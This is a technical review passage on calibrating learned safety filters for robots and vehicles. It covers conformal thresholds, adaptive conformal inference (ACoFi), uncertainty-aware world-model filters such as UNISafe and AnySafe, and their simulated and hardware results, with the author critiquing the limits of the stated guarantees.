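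The total number of runs for Pick-to-Learn is the size of the calibration set $C$, plus the number of picked states, plus 40 runs to fit the first function. $C$ probably accounts for most of the total. For example, with the settings for two variables and $\beta_2=5\%$, $C$ would need about 200 states, whereas the loop picks at most 70. The comparison also leaves out seeds where the loop had not stopped after 70 rounds, which favours the new method.

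Picking states near the boundary took about as many runs as picking them at random, partly because shrinking $a$ imposes a similar minimum number of rounds on both. But the boundary states were more informative, and with them the function tended to make fewer errors of both kinds.

The guarantee is weaker than a first look at the results suggests. Deglurkar and colleagues compare $\bar\varepsilon$ alone with the baselines' violation rates, but their theorem also adds $\alpha$ and $\eta$:

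| Variables | $\bar\varepsilon$ | $\alpha+\eta$ | Full limit on wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2% | 8% | about 10% |
| 3 | about 2% | 15% | about 17% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 20% | about 21% |

The iterative threshold's 5% limit in these tests covers only false successes within the accepted set, while the 10% limit covers both kinds of error over the whole state space, so the two can't be compared directly. If the accepted set covers a quarter of the state space and all the errors are false successes, up to 40% of accepted states could fail without violating the 10% limit. That limit rises with the number of variables, because Deglurkar and colleagues relaxed $\alpha$ and $\eta$ to keep the number of runs down.

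Pick-to-Learn therefore makes the predicted boundary more accurate overall with few runs, but it may leave more false successes than a strict threshold. An engineer who cares mainly about false successes could count only those as errors, since the proof works for any binary error. But a function that rejects every state would then have no errors, so the engineer would need to check the safe volume separately.

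### Shrinking the accepted set without simulated runs

*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) describes a method that targets false successes directly by repeatedly updating an existing value function with the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, without rollouts. The basic version, RefineCBF, guarantees safety once the updates have converged, but before then the accepted set can grow to include unsafe states. A variant called SafeAdapt-RefineCBF begins with a phase in which the updates can only shrink the set, and false successes decrease with every iteration, but the resulting function is more cautious. False successes here are states from which no policy could stay safe, so the decrease does not cover states from which the policy in use would fail but another could stay safe.

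## Adjusting the threshold while the system runs

Most of the corrections so far rely on states sampled before deployment. Once a filter is running, it affects which states the machine reaches, because the fallback policy takes it to states the task policy would not have reached. A threshold that worked for the sampled states can then be wrong for the states the machine now reaches. One remedy is to calibrate on runs that already include a filter, and another is to adjust the threshold during operation.

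### Calibrating on states from filtered runs

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, started with a nominal controller that pursues a task and ignores hazards. They added a learned value function $\tilde V$ and the fallback policy trained along with it. To set the threshold of this safety filter, they did the following:

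1. Run the system many times with a threshold of zero.
2. Pick one state at random from each run.
3. Simulate the fallback policy from that state and compute the value $V^{\pi}(s)$ that it achieves.
4. Record the overestimate, $\max\{0,\ \tilde V(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\}$.
5. Sort the $N$ overestimates and take the one in place $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the correction $\hat q$.

Tabbara and colleagues take only one state per run because successive states in a run are nearly alike. Two hundred states from one run would carry little more information than one. The rank argument behind split conformal prediction also requires calibration cases that are interchangeable with each other and with the new case. Calibration therefore takes a lot of simulation. They used 10,000 states, which took 10,000 filtered runs and 10,000 simulations of the fallback policy. With $\alpha=0.06$, $\hat q$ is the 9,401st-smallest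 overestimate.

Underestimates count as zero because they can only make the filter intervene too early. The deployed filter predicts the state $s'$ that the nominal action would lead to, and lets the nominal controller act if

$$\tilde V(s')-\hat q>0$$

This method also raises the threshold, but calculates it from the network's errors rather than from failures. Lin and Bansal's $\delta$ is the highest learned value of any failing state, so an error at a comfortably safe state does not affect it. Here, a state with a predicted value of +30 and an achieved value of +20 adds an overestimate of 10 to the list, even though the predicted sign was right. The threshold can therefore be higher than necessary.

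The correction limits false successes. If the filter accepts a state from which the fallback policy fails, then $\tilde V(s)>\hat q$ and $V^{\pi}(s)\le 0$, so the overestimate is larger than $\hat q$. At most about 6% of states have such an overestimate, provided that new states resemble the calibration states. This is a share of all states, so the share among accepted states can be higher. The limit is also per state rather than per run, and a run in the tests could pass through 200 states.

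Another gap arises because Tabbara and colleagues compute $V^{\pi}$ with the discounted equation, which can give a positive value to a run that ends in a late collision. If a simulation reaches its time limit without a failure, the calculation also uses the network's own estimate for the last state.

### Five networks instead of one

Tabbara and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and calibrated each one separately. In the combined filter, the nominal controller keeps control as long as at least one network gives the next state a positive corrected value, on the reasoning that one working fallback policy is enough to rescue the machine. If all five corrected values are zero or negative, the fallback policy with the highest value takes over. The filter can keep that policy until the nominal controller resumes, or choose again at every step.

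Under this rule, one overoptimistic network can keep the nominal controller active. Each corrected value may be too high in 6% of states, so in the worst case at least one of the five is too high in 30% of states, which the calibration does not account for.

The test was Li and colleagues' simulated highway overtaking problem. A run failed if the car hit another vehicle or left the road. Each filter had 50 runs with $\alpha=0.06$:

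| Controller | Correction $\hat q$ | Runs with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller alone | none | 46% |
| Filter with network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Filter with network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Filter with network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Filter with network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Filter with network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five, same fallback policy until the nominal controller resumes | one per network | 6% |
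| All five, new choice at every step | one per network | 4% |

Every filter was much safer than the nominal controller alone. The combined filter failed in two of 50 runs (4%), compared with an average of 8% for the five single networks. Tabbara and colleagues write that it matched the best network, although network 3 failed only once. With so few runs, a difference of one failure means little.

The ensemble is useful in practice because an engineer doesn't have to know which network is good. In this test, though, the engineer could have found a good one from the calibration errors. The five networks rank in the same order by $\hat q$ as by failure rate, so choosing the one with the smallest correction would have picked network 3.

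The results don't show how much the calibration itself helped, because Tabbara and colleagues don't report a failure rate for the same networks with a threshold of zero or how often the fallback policy was in control.

### How a new threshold changes the states visited

Tabbara and colleagues found no steady decrease in failures as $\alpha$ got smaller, although a smaller $\alpha$ raises the threshold and would be expected to make failures rarer. They suggest that 50 runs were too few to show a decrease, and that the higher threshold itself caused some failures. The fallback policies had trained in runs where they took over at a threshold of zero, so their training covered mainly states close to danger. With a higher threshold, they take over much earlier, in states that were rare in training, where they may act badly.

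They blame this effect for the 22% failure rate of network 2, which had the highest threshold. But a poor network would have a poor fallback policy as well as large overestimates, which lead to a high threshold. Network 2 also did badly across the range of $\alpha$ they tried, which suggests that the higher threshold was not the only cause.

The same change in visited states undermines the conformal guarantee. The calibration states come from runs with a threshold of zero, but the deployed filter uses $\hat q$, so the machine visits different states, where the network's errors may be larger. Recalibrating on runs with the new threshold would give another $\hat q$, which would change the states again.

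*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which this circle makes a safe system unsafe. Its controllers calibrate the error of a model of the system's motion rather than that of a learned value, but the problem is the same. The system has one variable $x$, which starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. The model predicts that a positive control input $u$ raises $x$ at rate $u$, but it actually lowers $x$ at rate $(1+x)u$.

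The original policy always applies $u=-0.3$, so $x$ rises and every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model's error stays below 1.34. A new controller uses 1.34 as its safety margin and applies an input of at least 0.84. This input moves $x$ away from zero in the model but towards zero in the real system, where $x$ crosses zero in every run. The model's error also exceeds 1.34 in every run, although the calibration was supposed to limit this to 10% of runs.

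A learned value function will rarely be as wrong as a model with the wrong sign, but the example shows that a cautious correction can do harm when it changes the controller's behaviour.

Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration assumption may not hold, so they add a separate test. They freeze the finished filter, run it from new random starting states and count the runs that fail. The count gives the same Beta distribution that Lin and Bansal used for sampled states, applied here to whole runs. This test is valid however the threshold was chosen, so calibration is only needed to find a promising filter. The combined filter failed in 2 of 50 runs, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 12% with 95% confidence, the same as in Feldman and colleagues' quadcopter test.

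Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead update the margin in rounds and allow for the effect of each change. Let $r_j$ be the current margin and $q_j$ the error bound measured while the controller uses it. Suppose that changing the margin by some amount can raise the model's error by at most $\kappa$ times that amount. The next margin is then the smallest one that satisfies

$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|$$

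If the margin is 1, the measured bound is 1.4 and $\kappa=0.2$, the next margin is 1.5. The extra 0.1 covers the additional error that the change from 1 to 1.5 could cause. If the controller can satisfy its safety condition with the larger margin, then, with a chosen confidence, at least a share $1-\alpha$ of runs in the next round is safe. $\kappa$ is difficult to find, and it depends on how sensitive the system is to changes in state and control. The derived bound on $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it can become too large to be useful in long runs.

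### Changing the threshold after each error

A test of the finished filter says little about conditions that change later, such as a wet road. Adaptive conformal inference is a method for data whose distribution may change over time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed checking each prediction once the outcome is known, and becoming more cautious after an error. Let $\alpha$ be the error rate that the user is willing to accept, and $\alpha_t$ the rate that the method uses at step $t$ to set the width of its prediction range. After each outcome, the method updates

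$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the step size. A lower $\alpha_t$ makes the next range wider.

With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one prediction in five is wrong. If errors are more frequent, the ranges widen until the error rate falls.

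The proof is short. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the method uses an unlimited range, which can't be wrong, so the next update raises $\alpha_t$ again. It therefore never falls below $-\lambda$. Adding up $T$ updates then limits the number of errors:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t\le\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1+\lambda}{\lambda T}$$

This is the half of Gibbs and Candès' result that matters for safety. If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.2, the error rate over 600 steps is at most 20.8%. With a step size of 0.005, which they used for daily stock prices, the limit would be 26.8%. A larger step size corrects the rate sooner but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

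The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so the limit holds even when a filter's decisions affect which states it encounters. However, it limits only the average error rate over time. A method could satisfy a 20% limit by giving an unlimited range four times out of five and a wrong range the fifth time. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive conformal methods generally do not give probabilistic guarantees when used for control.

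### Comparing a prediction with the next observation

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, built a safety filter on this method and called it ACoFi, short for Adaptive Conformal Filtering. The difficulty is that a safety value concerns the whole future, so its true value is not available one step later. ACoFi uses a substitute. Before the machine acts, the network predicts the value $Q(s_t,a_t)$ of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. After the next observation, the filter computes

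$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\,h(s_t)+\gamma\min\{h(s_t),\ \tilde V(s_{t+1})\}$$

$R_t$ is the right-hand side of the discounted equation that the network learned from, computed with the state the machine actually reached. If $R_t$ is lower than the prediction, the action turned out worse than expected. The filter adds the shortfall, $\max\{0,\ Q(s_t,a_t)-R_t\}$, to a list of all shortfalls so far. An error is a shortfall larger than the current allowance $q_t$.

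The filter then updates $\alpha_t$ and takes the new allowance $q_{t+1}$ from the sorted list of $N$ shortfalls, at place $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha_{t+1})\rceil$. The task policy may act next if

$$Q(s_{t+1},a_{\text{task}})\ge q_{t+1}+\gamma b+(1-\gamma)\,h(s_{t+1})$$

where $b$ is a small fixed threshold. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

Suppose the list holds nine shortfalls: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5. With $\alpha_t=0.2$, the allowance is the eighth, 0.7. Let $\gamma=0.98$ and $b=0.1$, and let the margin $h$ stay at 5, so that the last two terms of the threshold add up to about 0.2. Three steps might go as follows:

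| Step | Allowance | Predicted value | Value after next observation | Shortfall | New $\alpha_t$ | New allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.0 |

The error in step 1 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 1.7. The task action in step 2 has a predicted value of 1.9, so it still passes. If the value had been 1.2, the fallback policy would have taken over, although the old threshold would have let the action through. After step 2, the threshold falls to 1.2.

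When $\alpha_t$ falls below $1/(N+1)$, the allowance becomes infinite and the fallback policy acts regardless of the prediction. This also happens in the first few steps of a run with $\alpha_1=0.2$, because the list is still too short.

### What ACoFi limits

At each step, the prediction and the allowance give a lower bound on the learned value of the next state:

$$B_t=\frac{Q(s_t,a_t)-q_t-(1-\gamma)\,h(s_t)}{\gamma}$$

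Huriot and colleagues' theorem states that, in the long run, the learned value $\tilde V(s_{t+1})$ falls below $B_t$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. They call this a soft safety guarantee. It limits how often the filter underestimates its uncertainty, but it does not limit the failure rate.

Because the filter compares the network's prediction with the same network's output one step later, it can miss an error that persists from step to step. If the network is 2 metres too optimistic everywhere, then for the earlier example of a car braking 39 metres from the wall, it predicts +1 at each step and outputs +1 again at the next, ignoring the discount, so there is no shortfall. A shortfall appears only when the car is less than 1 metre from the wall and still moving at about 4.5 metres per second. ACoFi detects surprises, such as a speed that differs from the one in training. Huriot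 and colleagues assume that surprises accompany changes in real safety, which is plausible for disturbances but not for constant errors like this one.

According to their corollary, the task policy's actions lead to a learned value below $b$ in at most a share $\alpha$ of all steps. They also claim that this limit holds as a share of only the steps in which the task policy acts, but that doesn't follow. If the task policy acts in half of all steps and all the errors occur in those steps, a limit of 20% of all steps allows errors in 40% of the steps in which it acts.

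The filter also needs errors to learn. Huriot and colleagues treat early violations as the feedback that makes it more cautious. This is reasonable if an error means a somewhat lower value at the next step, but better behaviour later cannot undo a crash. They suggest carrying the list of errors over from one task to the next, so that a new task doesn't start with an empty list.

### ACoFi against a fixed threshold

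Both tests were simulations in which a world model turned camera images into the state that the value network used. In one, a car moved at constant speed to a goal, with two obstacles in the way. A run ended when the car had reached the goal five times, after about 600 steps. Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi, with $\alpha=0.2$, to a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.1, the value that gave that filter the best balance between safety and reaching the goal. They also disturbed the speed and steering at random in ways that the training had not included. The figures are averages per run over 16 runs:

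| Condition | Low-value steps, fixed threshold | Low-value steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed threshold | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed disturbed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering disturbed | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both disturbed | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

A low-value step is one where the learned value was 0.1 or lower. These steps are not collisions, which Huriot and colleagues do not report. Without a filter, the car had 15 to 20 low-value steps per run. All the controllers reached the goal every time.

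ACoFi had fewer low-value steps in each condition, but the fallback policy was in control for 1.4 to 2.2 times as many steps. Part of the difference may simply come from a stricter rule. Even with an allowance of zero, ACoFi's threshold is higher than the fixed one whenever the margin $h$ is above 0.1. A fixed threshold that triggered the fallback equally often might have done as well, as one raised by hand did for the ISAACS robot car.

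The other test gives better evidence that adapting helps. A car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard test problems, had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Its task policy came from a different learning method and ignored safety. Huriot and colleagues ran each controller 25 times for 1,000 steps, and here counted the steps with a learned value below zero:

| Controller | Steps with negative value | Fallback steps | Goals reached |
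|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.01 | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha=0.5$ | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha=0.4$ | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha=0.3$ | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha=0.2$ | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha=0.1$ | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With $\alpha=0.4$, ACoFi had less than a third as many negative-value steps as the fixed threshold, even though its fallback policy acted slightly less often. This suggests that ACoFi probably intervened at better moments. With either filter, the car reached about one goal per run, compared with six when the task policy drove alone.

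The measured rates are also far below the guaranteed limits. With $\alpha=0.1$, the learned value was negative in 2% of steps, whereas the theorem allows wrong bounds in 10%. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how the filter will perform, and the case for ACoFi depends on these simulations. Because they measure the learned value, we can't tell from them how many real collisions the filter prevented.

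### When a 99% shield achieves less

*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) compares a filter's predictions with completed runs. The network outputs the probability that a policy will reach its target without failing first, under random disturbances such as gusts of wind. A threshold of 0.99 is meant to accept only states with at least a 99% chance of success.

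The network served as a shield for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to move forward 6 metres without falling. A fast policy trained without disturbances controlled the robot at first. Before each step, the shield simulated the next state 100 times with random disturbances and averaged the predicted probabilities. If the average was below 0.99, a more cautious policy took over. Each run began in a state with a predicted probability above 0.99.

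The network had trained with disturbances of up to 0.15 metres per second in the robot's velocity. Fontanari and colleagues tested three levels, with 100 runs for each of 11 random seeds:

| Largest disturbance (m/s) | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.15 | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.20 | 83.1% | 91.0% |

With disturbances at the training level, the shield reduced failures from 9.2% to 2.8% of runs, which is still almost three times the 1% that the threshold suggests. With stronger disturbances, 9% of runs failed even with the shield, which prevented only about half of the failures instead of more than two thirds.

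The average of 97.2% could be below 99% by chance, because the results varied so much between seeds. But the standard deviation between seeds was 4.2 percentage points, more than twice what random disturbances alone would produce if every seed had the same chance of success, so some seeds must have done clearly worse than the average.

Fontanari and colleagues believe the gap arose because the fast policy led the robot into states unlike those in the training data, but they did not test this explanation. At the highest level, the disturbances were also stronger than in training, so the predicted probabilities would have been wrong even in familiar states.

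The shield's rule could produce such a gap even with an exact network. Suppose each action of the fast policy has a 1% chance of making the robot fall and otherwise leaves it in a state from which the cautious policy always succeeds. The average probability for the next state is exactly 0.99, so the shield allows the action. At the next step it allows another 1% risk, because the rule does not count the risks already taken. After 50 such steps, the robot would still be standing in only about 60% of runs.

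## Filters that judge safety from camera images

In ACoFi's tests, the state came from a world model that processed camera images. A world model's encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state, and its dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Researchers use world models for tasks that are hard to simulate, such as pulling a block out of a tower without toppling it. A safety value function trained with a world model inherits that model's errors.

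### Training on predicted runs

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train such a function as follows:

1. Record runs of the robot, with images, actions and a label at each step that marks visible failures.
2. Train the encoder and the dynamics model on the recordings.
3. Train a classifier $h(z)$ that is positive for safe latent states $z$ and negative for failures. It serves as the margin function.
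4. Encode images from the recordings, use the dynamics model to predict up to 20 or 30 steps onwards from each, and train the value function and a fallback policy on these predicted steps.

The last step uses the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, but replaces the real next state with a predicted one, $\hat z_{t+1}$. The robot doesn't move during this step, so the fallback policy can learn from predicted tower collapses without knocking over real towers. In operation, the filter checks the value of the latent state that the world model predicts will follow the task policy's action.

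This makes false successes harder to find. Lin and Bansal's threshold relies on simulated runs, but here the only simulator is the world model, so simulated runs can't expose errors that the world model itself causes. Runs on the real robot can expose them, but each failure means a fallen tower or a spilled bottle.

The braking car shows two ways in which a world model can cause a false success. The model can mispredict the future. If it was trained only on dry roads, it will wrongly predict that the car stops within 40 metres on a wet one. Its latent state can also lack information about the present. A single photograph of the wall from 50 metres away looks the same whether the car is travelling at 20 metres per second or 30, but at 20 the car stops in time, and at 30 it needs 90 metres and crashes. A latent state computed from that photograph alone doesn't contain the car's speed, so it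 can't distinguish the two cases.

### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that the recordings never covered. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly be somewhere safe, so a value function trained on such predictions rates the region as safe.

Their remedy, UNISafe, detects transitions that the world model has had little chance to learn. It trains five or ten extra networks to predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution $p_k$, and measures how much they disagree:

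$$u_{t+1}=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

$H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all $K$ networks predict the same distribution, the two terms cancel and $u$ is zero, even if that distribution is wide because the outcome is partly random. If they predict different outcomes, the mixture is more spread out than its members and $u$ is positive.

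A transition counts as unfamiliar if $u$ exceeds a threshold $u_{\max}$. UNISafe replaces the margin with

$$\min\{h(z),\ \kappa\,(u_{\max}-u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant, so an unfamiliar transition has a negative margin, just like a visible failure. The fallback policy then learns to avoid both. If even the fallback action would lead to an unfamiliar transition, an extended version of the filter stops the robot.

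Seo and colleagues set $u_{\max}$ by conformal prediction. For a simulated block-moving task, they held out 100 recorded runs. For each run, they found the level of $u$ that only 5% of the steps exceeded. They then sorted the 100 levels and used the 96th-smallest as $u_{\max}$. With a probability of at least 95%, at most 5% of the steps in a new run from the same source will count as unfamiliar.

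This guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of dangerous transitions that go undetected, because the calibration runs contain only familiar transitions. In a test with a simulated car that never entered the failure region in its recordings, the value function accepted 5% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold and 56% with a threshold 0.3 higher.

### What the detector did to failure rates

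Another simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. Its training data consisted of 1,000 runs that stayed clear of danger and 50 random ones. Without the detector, the value function accepted 30% of the states that an exact grid solution classed as unsafe, compared with 5% when the detector was used. The improvement depended on dangerous examples being scarce. When Seo and colleagues used 500 random runs instead of 50, the value functions with and without the detector were equally accurate.

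In the block-moving task, also simulated, an arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The table gives the shares of runs that failed or timed out for two task policies. The harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Task policy | Failed, no filter | Failed, ordinary latent filter | Failed, UNISafe | Unfinished, no filter | Unfinished, UNISafe |
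|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 41% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Imitation learning | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning, harder blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
| Imitation learning, harder blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% | 31% |

With the imitation policy, the ordinary filter led to slightly more frequent failures than no filter. Seo and colleagues found that the filter's fallback policy could choose unfamiliar actions whose safety the value function overestimated. UNISafe cut failures by roughly half or more, but more runs ended without completing the task.

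Seo and colleagues used a Franka arm playing Jenga to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had collapsed the tower, this time with a filter. The tower still fell in 82% of runs with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The ordinary filter failed this often even with its threshold raised from 0.05 to 0.2 to make the comparison fairer. UNISafe intervened more than twice as often. Because all 50 sequences were failures, the test doesn't measure how many good moves UNISafe would have interrupted.

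Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can also be wrong about familiar transitions. If all the extra networks learned the same mistake from the same recordings, they agree, so $u$ stays low and the detector may miss the error.

### Measuring the error from the next image

A more direct way to find prediction errors is to wait for the next observation. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the dynamics model predicted with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers once the new image arrives:

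$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$$

Their filter keeps a list of these errors and uses adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius $q_{t+1}$ from it. The radius grows after an unexpectedly large error and can shrink when predictions are good. The filter then considers every latent state within that radius of the next prediction:

$$\mathcal U_{t+1}=\{z:\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le\min(q_{t+1},q_{\max})\}$$

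This is the uncertainty set. The filter judges the task policy's action by the lowest value in the set,

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{z\in\mathcal U_{t+1}}V(z)$$

and hands over control if $\bar V$ is at or below the threshold. To find the minimum, it moves $z$ in small steps that lower $V$ and pulls it back whenever it leaves the set. This search can miss the true minimum.

The filter caps the radius at $q_{\max}$ because many points in the latent space correspond to no physical situation, and a large set would contain meaningless low values. Cao and Bansal calibrate $q_{\max}$ on whole recorded runs, as Seo and colleagues do for $u_{\max}$. At the start of a run, when the list of errors is still short, the filter uses the full radius $q_{\max}$.

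If the next inferred state falls inside the set, its learned value is at least the exact minimum. The theorem limits how often the state falls outside. An error can exceed the smaller of the two radii, $q_t$ and $q_{\max}$, only if it exceeds at least one of them. Adaptive conformal inference limits the share of steps where the error exceeds $q_t$ to about $\alpha$ in the long run. The calibration limits the share where it exceeds $q_{\max}$ to $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$. The total share of steps where the state falls outside the set is therefore at most $\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}$, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer.

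These limits are loose. In the simulated arm test, they allow errors outside the set in 30% of steps, with 95% probability. On hardware, they allow 45%, with 75% probability, and the extra term adds 11 percentage points in a run of 150 steps (ten seconds). The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the filter's own interventions can break that assumption. Cao and Bansal say their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

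They also call it reactive, which matters when the error concerns the fallback policy's actions. Suppose the world model assumes that the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but it can manage only 4.5. While the car travels at a steady 20 metres per second, every prediction is right and the set can shrink to almost nothing. The filter therefore waits until the wall is about 40 metres away before braking, although the car needs 44.4 metres to stop. The first prediction error appears only once the car is braking, when it is too late to stop before the wall.

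### Tests with a wrong world model

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with UNISafe, ACoFi and an ordinary latent filter that doesn't adapt.

Their first simulation is a single illustrative case in which a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the 1,500 training runs. The latent error rose sharply in the zone, and their filter steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit with the other filters. UNISafe's measure of disagreement stayed below its threshold until the collision. It was as low inside the slippery zone as on the rest of the map, so the extra networks were wrong in the same way.

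In the other simulation, a Franka arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the world model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. Cao and Bansal then made the world model worse by changing the length of its time step or delaying its images by two or four steps. Their filter now had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary filter. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the arm's state as unfamiliar and stalled the robot.

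For the hardware test, a Franka arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a miss counted as a failure. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws under each of three conditions with all four filters, 480 runs in total:

- Under normal conditions, every filter rescued a significant number of the throws that would have failed.
- When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many. ACoFi and the ordinary filter rescued few.
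- With images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the best competitor rescued half as many throws as the new filter.

Each condition had only 20 failed throws, so that last gap is at most ten runs. The replays also followed a fixed sequence of actions, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in the simulation. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. The robot's control rate allowed 67 milliseconds per step.

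### Can a value function reveal its own errors?

ACoFi also adapts to observations, but it uses the same value function for both the prediction and the target it compares it with, so it can miss errors that persist from step to step. Cao and Bansal point out that a wrong world model can cause such errors, because the value function learned from that model's predictions. In the slippery zone, ACoFi's shortfall stayed at zero for several steps because the learned value after each image was at least as high as predicted. The threshold didn't rise, and the car crashed.

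In ACoFi's defense, its target uses the state that the machine actually reached, so it does respond when a surprise lowers the learned value. It ignores surprises that leave the value unchanged, but many of those are harmless. A latent distance does not separate harmless surprises from dangerous ones. In the tomato test, for example, the latent error also spiked when the tomato bounced around in the dustpan, before the throw.

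Cao and Bansal's filter depends on the same learned value function $V$, and neither method repairs it. If $V$ is too high throughout the uncertainty set, its minimum over that set is also too high. Cao and Bansal also designed the delayed images and altered time steps to create latent prediction errors, which their filter measures and ACoFi doesn't. They report no test with the radius fixed at $q_{\max}$, so some of the benefit may come from general caution rather than from adapting the radius.

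Even so, the criticism holds for changes in how the machine moves, and the tomato test counted real misses rather than steps with a low learned value.

### Why a calibrated threshold can come off afterwards

A fixed safety filter has to learn in advance what counts as a failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) instead lets the user show the robot a picture of what to avoid, such as chocolates in a certain part of a table. The margin $h(z)$ is the negative of the similarity between the current latent state and the picture's latent state, so it rises as the scene becomes less like the picture.

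The user still has to decide how similar is too similar. Agrawal and colleagues collect pairs of images that the user regards as the same failure, and use conformal prediction to find a threshold $\delta$ that a chosen share of such pairs will not exceed. A state now counts as a failure if $h(z)\le\delta$, so the proper margin is $h(z)-\delta$. Retraining the value function for every new $\delta$ would be slow, but with an exact function there is no need. Subtracting a constant from every margin along a run lowers the smallest one by the same constant:

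$$\inf_{t\ge0}\{h(z_t)-\delta\}=\inf_{t\ge0}h(z_t)-\delta$$

The best policy also stays the same, because every policy's result drops by $\delta$. The discounted equation behaves in the same way. If one puts $h-\delta$ and $V-\delta$ into its right-hand side, the result is

$$(1-\gamma)(h-\delta)+\gamma\min\{h-\delta,\ \max_a V(\hat z_{t+1})-\delta\}=V(z_t)-\delta$$

The weights $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1, so the weighted $\delta$ terms sum to $\delta$. Therefore $V-\delta$ solves the equation for the new margin, and it is the new value function because the equation has only one solution. The filter can keep the old network and accept states with $V>\delta$.

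In a reach-avoid problem, this works only if the same constant is subtracted from both margins. Subtracting it from the failure margin alone doesn't change the value in states where the distance to the target limits it.

The argument assumes that $V$ is exact. The calibration data show how well similarity matches the user's idea of failure, but not how accurately the network predicts the future. Suppose a user wants the braking car to stop at least 5 metres from the wall, so $\delta=5$. From 44 metres away at 20 metres per second, the car stops 4 metres from the wall, so the filter should reject the state. If the network overestimates this distance by 2 metres, it outputs +6 and the filter accepts the state. Lin and Bansal compute their correction from the outcomes of sampled runs, so it would catch this error if one of those runs revealed it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the difference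 and assume that the network's errors are small.

In their simulated car test, the value function accepted 8.2% of unsafe states, averaged over 50 pictures, even with the similarity threshold calibrated to recognise 99.5% of matching pairs. A latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle accepted 4.1%, so part of the error may come from the value function's flexibility. Changing $\delta$ after training worked as intended. With thresholds for obstacle radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres.

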